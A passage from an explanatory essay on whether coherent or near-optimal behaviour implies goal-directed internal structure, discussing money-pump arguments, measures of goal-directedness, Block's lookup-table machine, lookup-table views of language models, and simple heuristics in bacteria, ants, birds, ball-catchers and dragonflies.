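The remaining option is to defend each axiom with a money pump, but Thornley thinks this fails for completeness. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar, so this agent instead has a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

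Suppose this agent has the egg and a dollar. It can swap them for the album, and can then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but making both loses it a dollar for nothing. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. He proves that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. The policy also protects it from every money pump for completeness. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for the other axioms, but those assume completeness.

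Thornley's claim that no utility function represents certain agents is compatible with Shah's claim that some utility function fits any behavior, because the two count different things as outcomes. No utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents Thornley's agent, but one over complete histories can still fit what the agent does, because a history includes what it turned down earlier.

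Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, because he defines preferences as dispositions to choose and wants only to model behavior. He objects to the axiom of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never accept any risk of C to get A. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. The agent gets a lower risk of C for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its behavior may look foolish. Bales thinks it is far from clear that advanced AI would avoid such behavior.

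Both objections succeed against the argument as stated. But they give less reason to expect advanced AI to lack goals, because an agent with preferential gaps or an extreme fear of C can still work hard for what it does prefer. Shah's objection is more basic, since it applies even to systems that have no preferences in the ordinary sense.

### A pressure toward coherence

Grace accepts that any behavior is consistent with maximizing expected utility, but denies that this makes the coherence argument useless. She is interested in which behavior is likely. Coherence can make some kinds of behavior more common than others without ruling any out.

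Her main point is that an incoherent system can produce behavior that looks coherent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second one to drive off eventually. Similarly, if the gym assistant really cares about money and memberships but weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a preference that makes its purchases look consistent. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and more coherent competitors may displace it.

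Grace expects such changes to be modest. A system that inconsistently trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, rather than develop a desire for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. She thinks the pressure favors goal-directed behavior because the repaired system wastes less and so pursues roughly its old aims more effectively. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still violate the axioms in Allais's puzzle after a very long period of evolution, and the pressure may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences.

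This seems right, but the argument now depends on a premise about the system's internal structure. The pressure from within applies only if something inside the system works as a preference and conflicts with something else there, and no representation theorem can show that. Grace admits that it is unclear when an internal mechanism counts as a preference. She suggests that it should tend to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again partly a test of behavior. Shah similarly concedes that he would expect goal-directed behavior from a system known to maximize an explicitly represented utility function, because a function that someone could write into a system would have to be fairly simple.

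Wentworth replied to Shah that coherence conditions have content once we specify which resources are limited and which outcomes matter. This argument doesn't depend on a system's internal structure. If we choose energy and food for a bacterium, the conditions imply that it won't take one route when another would get it as much food for less energy, and experiments could prove this wrong. A rock doesn't use resources to get anything, so there is nothing to test. Shah agreed that the conditions can be informative about a particular system. He also granted that maximizing expected utility is not an empty description if we know everything the system would do, including in situations that never arise. He still objected to arguments that start only from the assumption that an AI is intelligent, since that assumption doesn't tell us what the AI would do in any of those situations.

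Shah may have conceded too much here, because his construction starts from a complete policy, which already covers situations that never arise. Counterfactual behavior helps rule out utility functions when the same outcome appears in many choices and the function has to give it the same number each time. We could, for example, offer the gym assistant the same three deals in another order, or without a sales program to talk to, but we would still have to decide that these are the same deals.

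### When a goal helps to predict

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as sound but thinks it misses that if modeling a system as maximizing expected utility is a *good idea*, and not merely possible, then the system's behavior will seem goal-directed.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed a similar standard. We adopt what he called the *intentional stance* when we treat a system as having beliefs and goals and predict that it will pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. On Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing these states to the extent that doing so helps us predict the system's behavior. This standard excludes Shah's utility functions, which do not help predict the next twitch.

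Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned this into a statistical comparison in 2018. They calculate the probability that a system is an "agent", whose behavior follows from a goal, rather than "just a device", which maps inputs to outputs. They assign a higher prior probability to utility functions that a short program can compute, so a function that lists thousands of unrelated twitches gets a very low one. Armstrong and Mindermann found that a preference for simplicity was not enough on its own, but Orseau and colleagues also fix the planner by assuming that agents take the best action most of the time and otherwise act at random.

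Suppose the agent hypothesis gives a mouse a 0.9 chance of turning toward cheese at each junction, and the device hypothesis gives it 0.5. The probability of ten turns toward the cheese in a row is then about 0.35 (0.9¹⁰) under the agent hypothesis and about 0.001 (0.5¹⁰) under the device hypothesis, a ratio of about 357 before rounding. If we thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, seeing those ten turns raises the probability of "agent" above 99%. But a different device hypothesis, that the mouse always turns toward the stronger smell, would predict the ten turns better than either. The result therefore depends on which devices we include and how likely we thought each one was beforehand.

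MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that has no separate device hypothesis. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random. When the system can observe the current state of its environment, their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is

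MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | s) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here D stands for each decision, s is the situation in which the system makes it, and n_D is the number of available options. The policy π_β predicts what a system pursuing U would do. For a single decision, it gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). β represents competence: at β = 0 the predicted choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the real policy π, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal. "Maximum entropy" means that π_β is as random as possible for a given level of success, and so adds no further assumptions.

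In their main example, cheese is to the left or right of a mouse, which moves toward it with probability 0.8. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with one decision between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

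A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score. That would be sensible, but it would require assuming that the mouse is not trying to get the cheese and always failing, which is the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described.

MEG handles Shah's construction by letting the investigator choose which variables utility may depend on. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs. If the variables include only effects on the environment, a high score is harder to get, but a goal-directed system can still get a low score if it pursues something the investigator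 didn't think to measure.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent toward it. They made the task easier by adding goal squares, and computed an optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like strong pursuit of those squares alone, and the best-fitting goal was narrower than the reward the policy was designed to maximize.

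Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that problems like this prevent any objective measurement. In one of their examples, a maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. MEG mostly avoids this problem because it gives every mouse in that maze a score of 0. Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and the same runs may fit all three. They also point out that when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This describes MEG fairly, although its score is objective in the limited sense that two investigators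 who choose the same variables and utility functions should get the same number.

However good the fit, the claim is still about behavior, because the formula uses no fact about the system except its policy π. Any two systems with the same policy get the same score. For example, a mouse that plans each move and a two-entry table that always makes the same correct moves would both score 0.69.

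## Lookup tables that match intelligent behavior

A two-entry table can score as well as a planning mouse because it has only two situations to deal with. Conversation has vastly more, but Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that the same trick would work there in principle. He was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to the definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. ("Intelligent" here means able to think at all, rather than clever.)

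### Block's machine

Suppose the test lasts an hour. Nobody can type more than a limited amount in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Building and running the machine takes four steps:

1. A very large team lists every opening remark the judge could type and writes one sensible reply to each. To stay consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. After each reply, the team lists everything the judge could type next and writes a reply to each of those remarks.
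3. The team continues until every branch of the resulting tree covers a full hour.
4. During the test, the machine follows the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply stored there.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so it meets the definition. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. A person could know the machine's complete policy for the hour and still not know what that processing is.

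The example can be extended beyond typing. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures can occur in a given time, so a table could in principle control a robot by listing a movement for each sequence.

Block doesn't conclude that intelligence requires one particular internal structure. In another example, we trade with Martians, enjoy their movies and publish in their journals, and then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. For instance, they might reason directly with sentences of ordinary language, while we first translate the sentences into a more logical form. Block says that denying their intelligence on these grounds would be "crude human chauvinism". Psychologism only requires that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behavior. He thinks the table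 lacks some "richness" that intelligence needs, perhaps to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more about it. He also thinks that programmed machines can be intelligent, and that if we gave a machine mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own.

### How large the table would be

Block roughly estimated the table's size. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

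McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, worked out a more careful figure. If the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time, using 95 possible characters, there are 95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸, possible messages. Most are gibberish, so he restricted the judge to 10,000 common words, with small allowances for punctuation and invented words, which leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes (cubes about 10⁻³⁵ meters across), too few to hold the replies to even the first message. With 50 exchanges, the tree has about (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ branches. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently an arithmetical slip that doesn't affect his argument.) The table must also store the timing of each reply, because Aunt Bertha would take longer over a hard division than an easy sum.

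Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked instead how long a test such a machine could pass. People speak at about 200 words a minute, and he estimated that each word carries about 5 bits of information, since English is fairly predictable. Conversation therefore carries β = 16.7 bits a second. A table that can store S bits can cover a conversation of at most

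t = log₂(S) / β

seconds. Each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or about 100,000. If every Planck volume in the universe stored one bit, S would be about 2⁶¹⁰ and the test could last 36.6 seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds.

Even this limit is too high, because signals need time to cross the store. Accounting for the speed of light reduces it to about 27 seconds. It falls to 18 seconds if the amount of information a region can hold depends on its surface area, as work on quantum gravity suggests. For a sphere with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in each cubic centimeter, the limit would be less than six seconds.

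Block replied to the size objection that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of what intelligence is. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is inside an actual system. If a system can respond sensibly for several minutes to whatever a judge might type, we can infer from Shieber's calculation that it isn't a pure table. This inference relies on physics as well as behavior, and it requires an unpredictable judge, since a small table could hold a single conversation that its makers knew in advance.

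One could amend the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without exponentially growing resources. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, because the amended definition includes a condition on internal processing. He also suggests shrinking the table with programming tricks. McDermott replies that nobody has found tricks that would shrink it enough without doing ordinary AI research. For example, a program could store the judge's name in memory and use one set of branches for every judge. This saves a lot of space, but the program is no longer just a table.

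### Is the fault in the behavior?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. He thinks the example even supports a version of behaviorism.

For this to be true, the machine's behavior must fall short of an intelligent person's somewhere. It might do so because its replies can't take account of anything that happened after the team wrote them, or because it has nothing to say once the hour is over. Block considered both. He replied that the team could imitate an intelligent castaway who hasn't heard any news for 25 years, and that people can't talk forever either, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. These replies work for a test whose length the team knows in advance. They are weaker if we ask how the machine would carry on after the hour,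 because a person would keep talking and the machine would not, and in that sense their policies differ.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes a related argument about arithmetic. A speaker of Chinese can add any two numbers named in Chinese. Because there are infinitely many such pairs, a finite rulebook that can do the same must contain a general method, such as adding digit by digit and carrying. The argument is sound for an unlimited range of questions. But a judge with an hour to type can choose from only finitely many numbers, so the argument doesn't rule out a table for Block's test. Ruling one out requires the calculations about storage.

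### Who filled the table

Block accepts, up to a point, that the intelligence shown in the machine's replies belongs to the team that programmed it. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he doesn't think the machine is unintelligent because its replies are borrowed. In a footnote, he says that if a cosmic accident had produced the same machine, it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary.

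A two-way radio also gives sensible replies that someone else thought of. Block distinguishes it from the lookup table because the person at the other end of the radio hears the questions, while the team that writes the table finishes before the judge types anything. McDermott doubts that the delay matters. He starts with an actor who answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, then replaces the actor with a crowd that records a reply to every possible message just before the judge sends one. A larger crowd works two messages ahead, and so on until the recorded replies cover the whole hour. The judge is still talking to the actors at every stage, so McDermott rules out tables that people have filled in by acting out the conversations.

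McDermott then describes another way to make the table. Suppose cognitive scientists have written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's thinking. It repeatedly reads a message, updates a store of beliefs and types a reply. Compilers can make a program run faster by replacing a loop with written-out copies of its contents, which is a standard method. McDermott proves that one can expand Aunt Bertha's program this way for an hour's worth of messages, with a separate branch for every message the judge could send, and then simplify it until it is equivalent to the table. Every step preserves the program's behavior. He asks at which step an intelligent program would stop being intelligent, and concludes that we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent too.

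This is a fairly weak defense of the table. Small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step makes the difference. Also, to simplify a branch, the compiler has to work out what the program would reply there. Doing this for every branch amounts to running Aunt Bertha's program through every possible conversation and recording the results. If the program has a mind, these records look much like the recordings of actors that McDermott ruled out.

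But his proof is useful for structural claims. The original program's store of beliefs might include an entry giving her husband's name as Herb. Changing that entry would change her answers to many questions about him. After compilation, as McDermott describes it, the store is no longer needed, and "Herb" appears as the reply in a huge number of branches. Changing any single entry in the table would not make it consistently call him Fred. Whether or not the table is intelligent, the compiler has kept the policy and removed the part that served as a model.

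It is reasonable to suspect that some planning went into any table this good, but that wouldn't put a planner inside the table. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant conjectures that agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture, and his conjecture has to allow for planning that happened before the system existed. A system with an author can still do something new. Choi notes that a rulebook with general rules can answer questions its author never considered, although the author's understanding went into writing it.

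### How many answers rule out a table

If we know a program's length, we can sometimes rule out a lookup table without assuming anything about the size of the universe. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, derived a bound for programs that search a stored list of every input and output. Such a table needs more entries as the number of correct answers grows, while a program that calculates the function stays the same length however many inputs we try.

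Suppose the table holds N input-output pairs, and so 2N entries. To save space, it can replace each string with a short code word. Let string i appear nᵢ times and have a code word of lᵢ bits. The total length of the table is then

L = Σ nᵢlᵢ, where Σ nᵢ = 2N.

If the program is to tell where one code word ends and the next begins, the lengths must satisfy the *Kraft–McMillan inequality*, Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. This prevents all the code words from being very short. L is smallest when the sum equals 1 and each 2^(−lᵢ) is proportional to nᵢ, so that the most common strings get the shortest code words. This gives lᵢ = log₂(2N/nᵢ), and the shortest possible table has

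L = Σ nᵢ log₂(2N/nᵢ) bits.

If no string appears twice, every nᵢ is 1, and the bound becomes 2N log₂(2N).

For example, suppose a 10,000-bit program seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. We test it on distinct inputs that don't already end in a thousand zeros, so no string appears twice among the inputs and outputs. After 500 correct answers, a table would need at least 1,000 × log₂(1,000) = 9,966 bits. The bound passes 10,000 bits at 502 answers, which rules out a pure table. A real table would be longer than the bound, which doesn't count the code that searches the table and translates between strings and code words.

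The bound is much weaker when outputs repeat. If half the answers to 500 different questions are "yes" and half are "no", the formula gives about 5,980 bits, and ruling out a table in the same program would take nearly 800 answers. Policies often repeat outputs because many systems choose among only a few actions. The five-entry table in the corridor, for example, has only two outputs, "right" and "stop".

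The bound also assumes that the table stores its inputs. A program could instead use a *hash function* to turn each input into a number, then look up the output at that position in a list. Harwood accepted a reader's point that the bound would then depend on the number of distinct outputs. If we apply the same calculation to the outputs alone, N different outputs need N log₂ N bits, so about 1,000 different answers are enough to reach 10,000 bits. If the answers are only "yes" and "no", in equal numbers, each adds one bit, so reaching 10,000 bits takes 10,000 answers.

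Many programs are part table and part calculation. One of Harwood's examples takes the last digit of a number and looks up that digit's square in a short table. The program is right for every whole number. Harwood counts it as really computing the function, because taking the last digit captures something about how the function works. He describes his result as a "very weak" selection theorem, because it draws a conclusion about a program's structure from its behavior and an assumption about its length, which is already a fact about structure.

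This argument shows only that the program isn't a pure table. The program might compute some other function that agrees with the right one on the inputs we tried. Even if it computes the right function, it need not plan anything. Neither adding zeros to a string nor stepping toward a stronger smell requires a goal or a map.

### The lookup-table view of language models

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, survey the debate about GPT-4 and its predecessors. They suggest treating the claim that language models are "Blockheads", the philosophers' name for Block's machine, as a null hypothesis for evidence to refute. There is some reason to take the claim seriously, since neural networks can memorize random labels for millions of examples, where there is no rule to learn, and a model's training data may include the questions researchers later use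 to test it. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can recite their training data but can also combine patterns from it to produce something new.

A table with an entry for every prompt is not a serious possibility. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from that period, has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ prompts of four words, and even if only one in a thousand makes sense, there are about nine times as many sensible prompts as bits in the model. Ruling out a table by testing would be much harder, since Harwood's bound would require about 16 billion different questions, each with a different correct answer. These calculations do not show how much of a model's behavior comes from smaller tables.

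In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that stored associations can't explain everything models do. The opposing view is that a model retrieves patterns it memorized in training, perhaps with some randomness. The usual test is to give the model something unlike its training data. Someone with a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 can't look up 13 × 12, but someone who knows how to multiply can work it out.

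Yetman's first example is the network that learned to predict moves in Othello. The researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, then tested it on games from the whole tree. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original network. A table of move sequences would have had no entries for many of those games.

In the second example, researchers gave a language model 60 pairs of numerical color codes and names, all from one part of the color spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers shuffled the pairs at random. Because the model might have remembered the names from its training, the researchers also rotated the whole color space, which changed every pairing but kept the relations between the colors. The model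 then scored 36%. It was far from reliable, but memorized pairs would not explain why it did equally well after the rotation.

A defender of the table view could say that models retrieve approximate matches. Yetman describes a translation program that sorts English words into buckets by the pairs of letters they contain. It has never seen "kitty", but "kitty" shares enough pairs with "kitten" for the program to translate it as *chaton*. Yetman replies that these buckets are themselves representations of features of the input, so approximate matching explains how a model might use representations and is not an alternative to them. That is a fair reply, but a program can represent which letters a word contains without having a world model or a goal.

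Yetman accepts that models sometimes look answers up, and that flexible behavior can't by itself show that a system uses representations. A driver who finds her way to a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have used a map, tried every route or had a lucky habit of turning right. If she failed to get there, that would not settle whether she had used a map either, as with the programs in the corridor. Yetman turns to probes and interventions on a language model's internal activity to tell such cases apart.

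## Simple rules behind near-optimal behavior in animals and people

Many animals do nearly as well as if they had calculated the best action. In several cases, researchers have found that a much simpler rule produces the behavior. They usually discovered this by creating a situation in which the rule and the calculation lead to different actions, as with the moved food and the fence in the corridor.

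### Catching a ball

One way to catch a fly ball is to calculate where it will land. *Embodied Heuristics* gives a formula for the ball's path that requires the ball's initial speed, angle and mass and the friction of the air, but still ignores wind and spin. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a player behaves as if he had solved such equations, which is an as-if claim like Friedman's about billiards. Dawkins then added that subconsciously "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on", which is a claim about internal structure.

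In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could manage without the calculation. Consider the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon, which is its height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If we ignore the air, a ball that has been flying for t seconds and has T seconds left is at height ½gtT, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is v, it is vT away from the place where it will land. For a fielder standing there, the tangent is therefore gt/2v, which rises at a steady rate. For example, these are the tangents for a ball that travels 40 meters in 3.5 seconds:

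| Fielder's position | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m too far forward | 0.48 | 1.04 | 2.71 |
| At the landing point | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| 3 m too far back | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

So the fielder should run back if the ball's image is rising faster and faster, and forward if its rise is slowing down. Someone who keeps the rise steady will arrive where the ball does. In 1995, Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed a different rule, in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image follows a straight line. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that neither rule requires predicting the ball's future location. McBeath and others later put small cameras on the heads of two dogs catching Frisbees. The dogs kept the Frisbee's image moving in a straight line at a constant speed, and started a new line when the Frisbee swerved sharply.

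These rules are as-if claims until someone tests them against alternatives. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren ran such a test in 2009, using virtual balls whose vertical motion changed in mid-flight. People ran as Chapman's rule implies, not as they would have if they were keeping the ball's image on a straight line or had predicted the landing point from the early part of the flight.

A newer experiment by Aguado and López-Moliner, *The predictive outfielder* (2025), supports prediction. People ran toward virtual balls under normal gravity and under gravity 10% stronger or weaker. The study compared an extended version of Chapman's rule with a model that keeps updating a prediction. The model divides the ball's known diameter by the angle it fills in the eye to get its distance. It then calculates the ball's upward speed from that distance and the rate at which the ball climbs,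 and divides twice that speed by g to get the flight time. A player who assumes too low a value for g will therefore overestimate the flight time.

When the simulated gravity was stronger, the participants' paths veered further from the ball, as the predictive model predicted. The optical rule predicted the opposite, and giving it more adjustable parameters did not help. The best fit used a weighted average of Earth's gravity (19%) and the simulated gravity (81%) as the value for g. If the simulated gravity were 10% stronger than Earth's, a player using this average would overestimate the flight time by about 2%.

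This is good evidence against the optical rule in that task, although the ball always landed within three meters of the player's starting point. The two models make almost the same predictions at normal gravity, so Fink's experiment could not have distinguished between them. Aguado and López-Moliner don't conclude that players store a value for gravity. They lean toward treating it as a description of the constraints on good performance, and allow that some combination of optical cues could serve the same purpose.

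Catching also involves judging whether the ball is within reach. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not use Chapman's rule to make this judgment.

### Bacteria climbing a gradient

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in nearly straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that turn it in a random direction. It still travels toward food. An ideal swimmer would detect the direction in which the concentration of food rises and go that way, but a bacterium is too small to do this by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in a gradient that bacteria can follow, these concentrations differ by only 1 part in 10,000. At low concentrations, only about 60 molecules might be near each end, so random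 fluctuations would be far larger than the difference.

The bacteria could instead compare the present concentration with the concentration a moment ago. Macnab and Koshland tested this by putting *Salmonella*, which swims in the same way, into a device that changed the concentration of an attractant everywhere around them in about 0.2 seconds. After the change there was no gradient, so bacteria that compared their two ends should have swum normally. But when the concentration rose, the bacteria swam unusually smoothly, for as long as five minutes after some changes. When it fell, they tumbled frequently and took about 12 seconds to return to normal.

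The bacterium's rule is to tumble less when conditions are improving and more when they are getting worse. Suppose it swims at 30 micrometers a second along a line, and its runs last an average of 1.1 seconds toward the food and 0.9 seconds away from it. Including the time spent tumbling, it would approach the food at nearly 3 micrometers a second. Macnab and Koshland suggested that the bacterium might compare present and past conditions through two chemical reactions to the attractant, one fast and one slow, with opposite effects on tumbling. Such a cell would carry information about the recent past, but nothing in it would correspond to a map or even to the direction of the food.

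Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that this sensing is much less accurate than physics allows, contrary to what most researchers had believed for almost 50 years. They measured signaling inside single cells and compared the information it carried about changes in concentration with the information available from molecules arriving at the cell's surface. In shallow gradients, the signaling carried about 1% of the available information. A cell can misjudge the gradient on many runs and still make progress on average, but Howard Berg and Edward Purcell's argument for the older view assumed that it has to be right on each run.

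Mattingly and colleagues found that *E. coli* climbs gradients at close to the highest speed possible with the information it gets, which is about 0.01 bits a second in a centimeter-long gradient. Endres (2026) reports in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that an ideal cell climbed a few times faster in simulations. The same swimming is therefore near-optimal if we take the cell's noisy sensing as given, but far from optimal if we don't. Endres also describes a third standard, on which the bacterium secures the highest minimum uptake of food across all patterns of concentration. Someone who wants to call the behavior optimal can choose among these standards, much as one can choose what a utility function depends on.

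### Ants measuring a nest

When the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* loses its nest, scouts inspect cracks in rocks and reject those too small for the colony. They do this in the dark, in spaces much larger than they can sense at once. An exact method would map the walls and compute the area. Mallon and Franks, in *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, tested three simpler possibilities: that scouts measure the length of the walls, that they measure the average distance they can walk before hitting a wall, or that they lay a scent trail on a first visit and notice how often they cross it on a second.

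The third rule is based on a result in geometry. If two sets of lines with total lengths L and S lie at random on a surface and cross N times, the area is approximately

A = 2SL / πN.

Scouts typically walked 726 millimeters on the first visit and 498 on the second. With those lengths, the formula gives an area of about 660 square millimeters for 350 crossings and half that for 700. An ant that keeps both walks about the same length does not need the formula, because fewer crossings always mean a bigger nest.

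Mallon and Franks gave colonies choices between a nest of standard size and various alternatives:

| Alternative to the standard nest | Colonies choosing standard | Colonies choosing the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Five-eighths of the area | 15 | 0 |
| Half the area, same length of wall | 10 | 3 |
| Same area, with a partial barrier down the middle | 6 | 9 |
| Half the area, with about half of the first trail removed | 12 | 8 |

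Ants that measured the walls would have had no preference in the second test. Ants that measured the distance between collisions would have avoided the nest with the barrier in the third. For the last test, the experimenters covered the floor with a sheet with holes over half its area, and pulled it out after 15 minutes. This removed about half the trail, so a scout should have crossed the rest about as often as it would cross a whole trail in a full-size nest.

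Eight of 20 colonies then chose the small nest. Mallon and Franks emphasize that this is not significantly different from an even split, but a sample of 20 colonies is only weak evidence that the colonies had no preference. A better comparison is an earlier test in which only one of 16 colonies chose a half-size nest. In *Measurement of Space*, Şahin and Franks later simulated the test with a robot and found that the altered nest should seem slightly larger than a standard one. They suggest that some colonies may have rejected it because it seemed too large, or because the missing trail near the walls made the walls seem broken.

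The evidence for the trail rule is still fairly strong, because other observations fit it. On their second visit, six of nine scouts slowed where they crossed their own trail. When the experimenters swapped in a nest that a different ant had explored, scouts spent as long there as on a first visit. The trail also meets the standard for information that a system uses, since changing it changed the ants' choices in the predicted direction. But much of this information is on the nest floor, not inside the ant.

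### Leaving a patch

A bird feeding in a bush finds fewer berries the longer it stays, but flying to another bush takes time. Under the *marginal value theorem*, which the ecologist Eric Charnov proved in 1976, the best time to leave is when the bird's rate of finding berries falls to the average rate it can achieve over the whole habitat, including travel time.

Suppose a bird finds 10√t berries in t minutes at a bush, and the next bush is 4 minutes away. It does best to stay 4 minutes, which gives 20 berries every 8 minutes, or 2.5 a minute. By then it is also finding berries at 2.5 a minute, or one every 24 seconds. So the bird could leave whenever it has gone about 24 seconds without a berry, instead of computing averages.

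If the bushes are 9 minutes apart, the best stay becomes 9 minutes, and the bird should leave when the gap between berries reaches about 36 seconds. A bird that kept to the old rule would leave too early, but it would still get 20 berries every 13 minutes, only 8% below the best possible rate. The rule would therefore be hard to detect from how well the bird eats, and a much better test would be to change the travel time and watch when the bird leaves.

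In the 1970s, Jeffrey Waage found a different rule in *Venturia canescens*, a wasp that lays its eggs in caterpillars. In his account, the caterpillars' scent gives the wasp a tendency to stay in a patch. The tendency fades with time but strengthens with each egg the wasp lays, and the wasp leaves when the tendency gets too weak. Wasps even searched scented patches that contained no caterpillars, which a forager with the full knowledge that Charnov's theorem assumes would have left at once.

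In 1995 Gerard Driessen and colleagues found that laying an egg made wasps of the same species leave sooner. Either rule can be close to optimal in the right habitat. If caterpillars live in clumps, finding one suggests more are nearby, but if most patches hold about the same number, each one found leaves one fewer to find. So even if we know that a wasp forages nearly optimally, we can't tell from that alone whether success makes it stay longer or leave sooner.

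### Dragonflies predict

Dragonflies fly to where their prey is going to be. They may do this by following another simple rule, keeping the prey's image at a fixed place on the eye, but *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* reports that their paths fit several other steering strategies equally well.

Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues therefore measured more than the path, as reported in the University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature*. They put reflective markers on dragonflies' heads and bodies, filmed them chasing fruit flies or artificial prey, and calculated how the prey's image moved across the eye. The dragonflies turned their heads almost exactly in time with the movements that would otherwise have caused the image to drift, whereas a dragonfly that only reacted would turn its head after the drift had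 begun. Most of the dragonflies' maneuvers didn't follow any change in the prey's motion.

The team concluded in *Nature* that dragonflies use internal models to predict how their own motion and the prey's will move the image, and use vision to correct for unexpected turns. The timing is strong evidence for prediction, because a reaction cannot come before its cause, but it is weaker evidence of how elaborate the models are. *Predictive saccades and decision making in the beetle-predating saffron robber fly* notes that animals of all kinds, including fruit flies, predict the sensory effects of their own movements, and that predicting an independent target is the part that requires an internal model. For steadily moving prey, that model might only have to assume that the prey will keep moving the same way.

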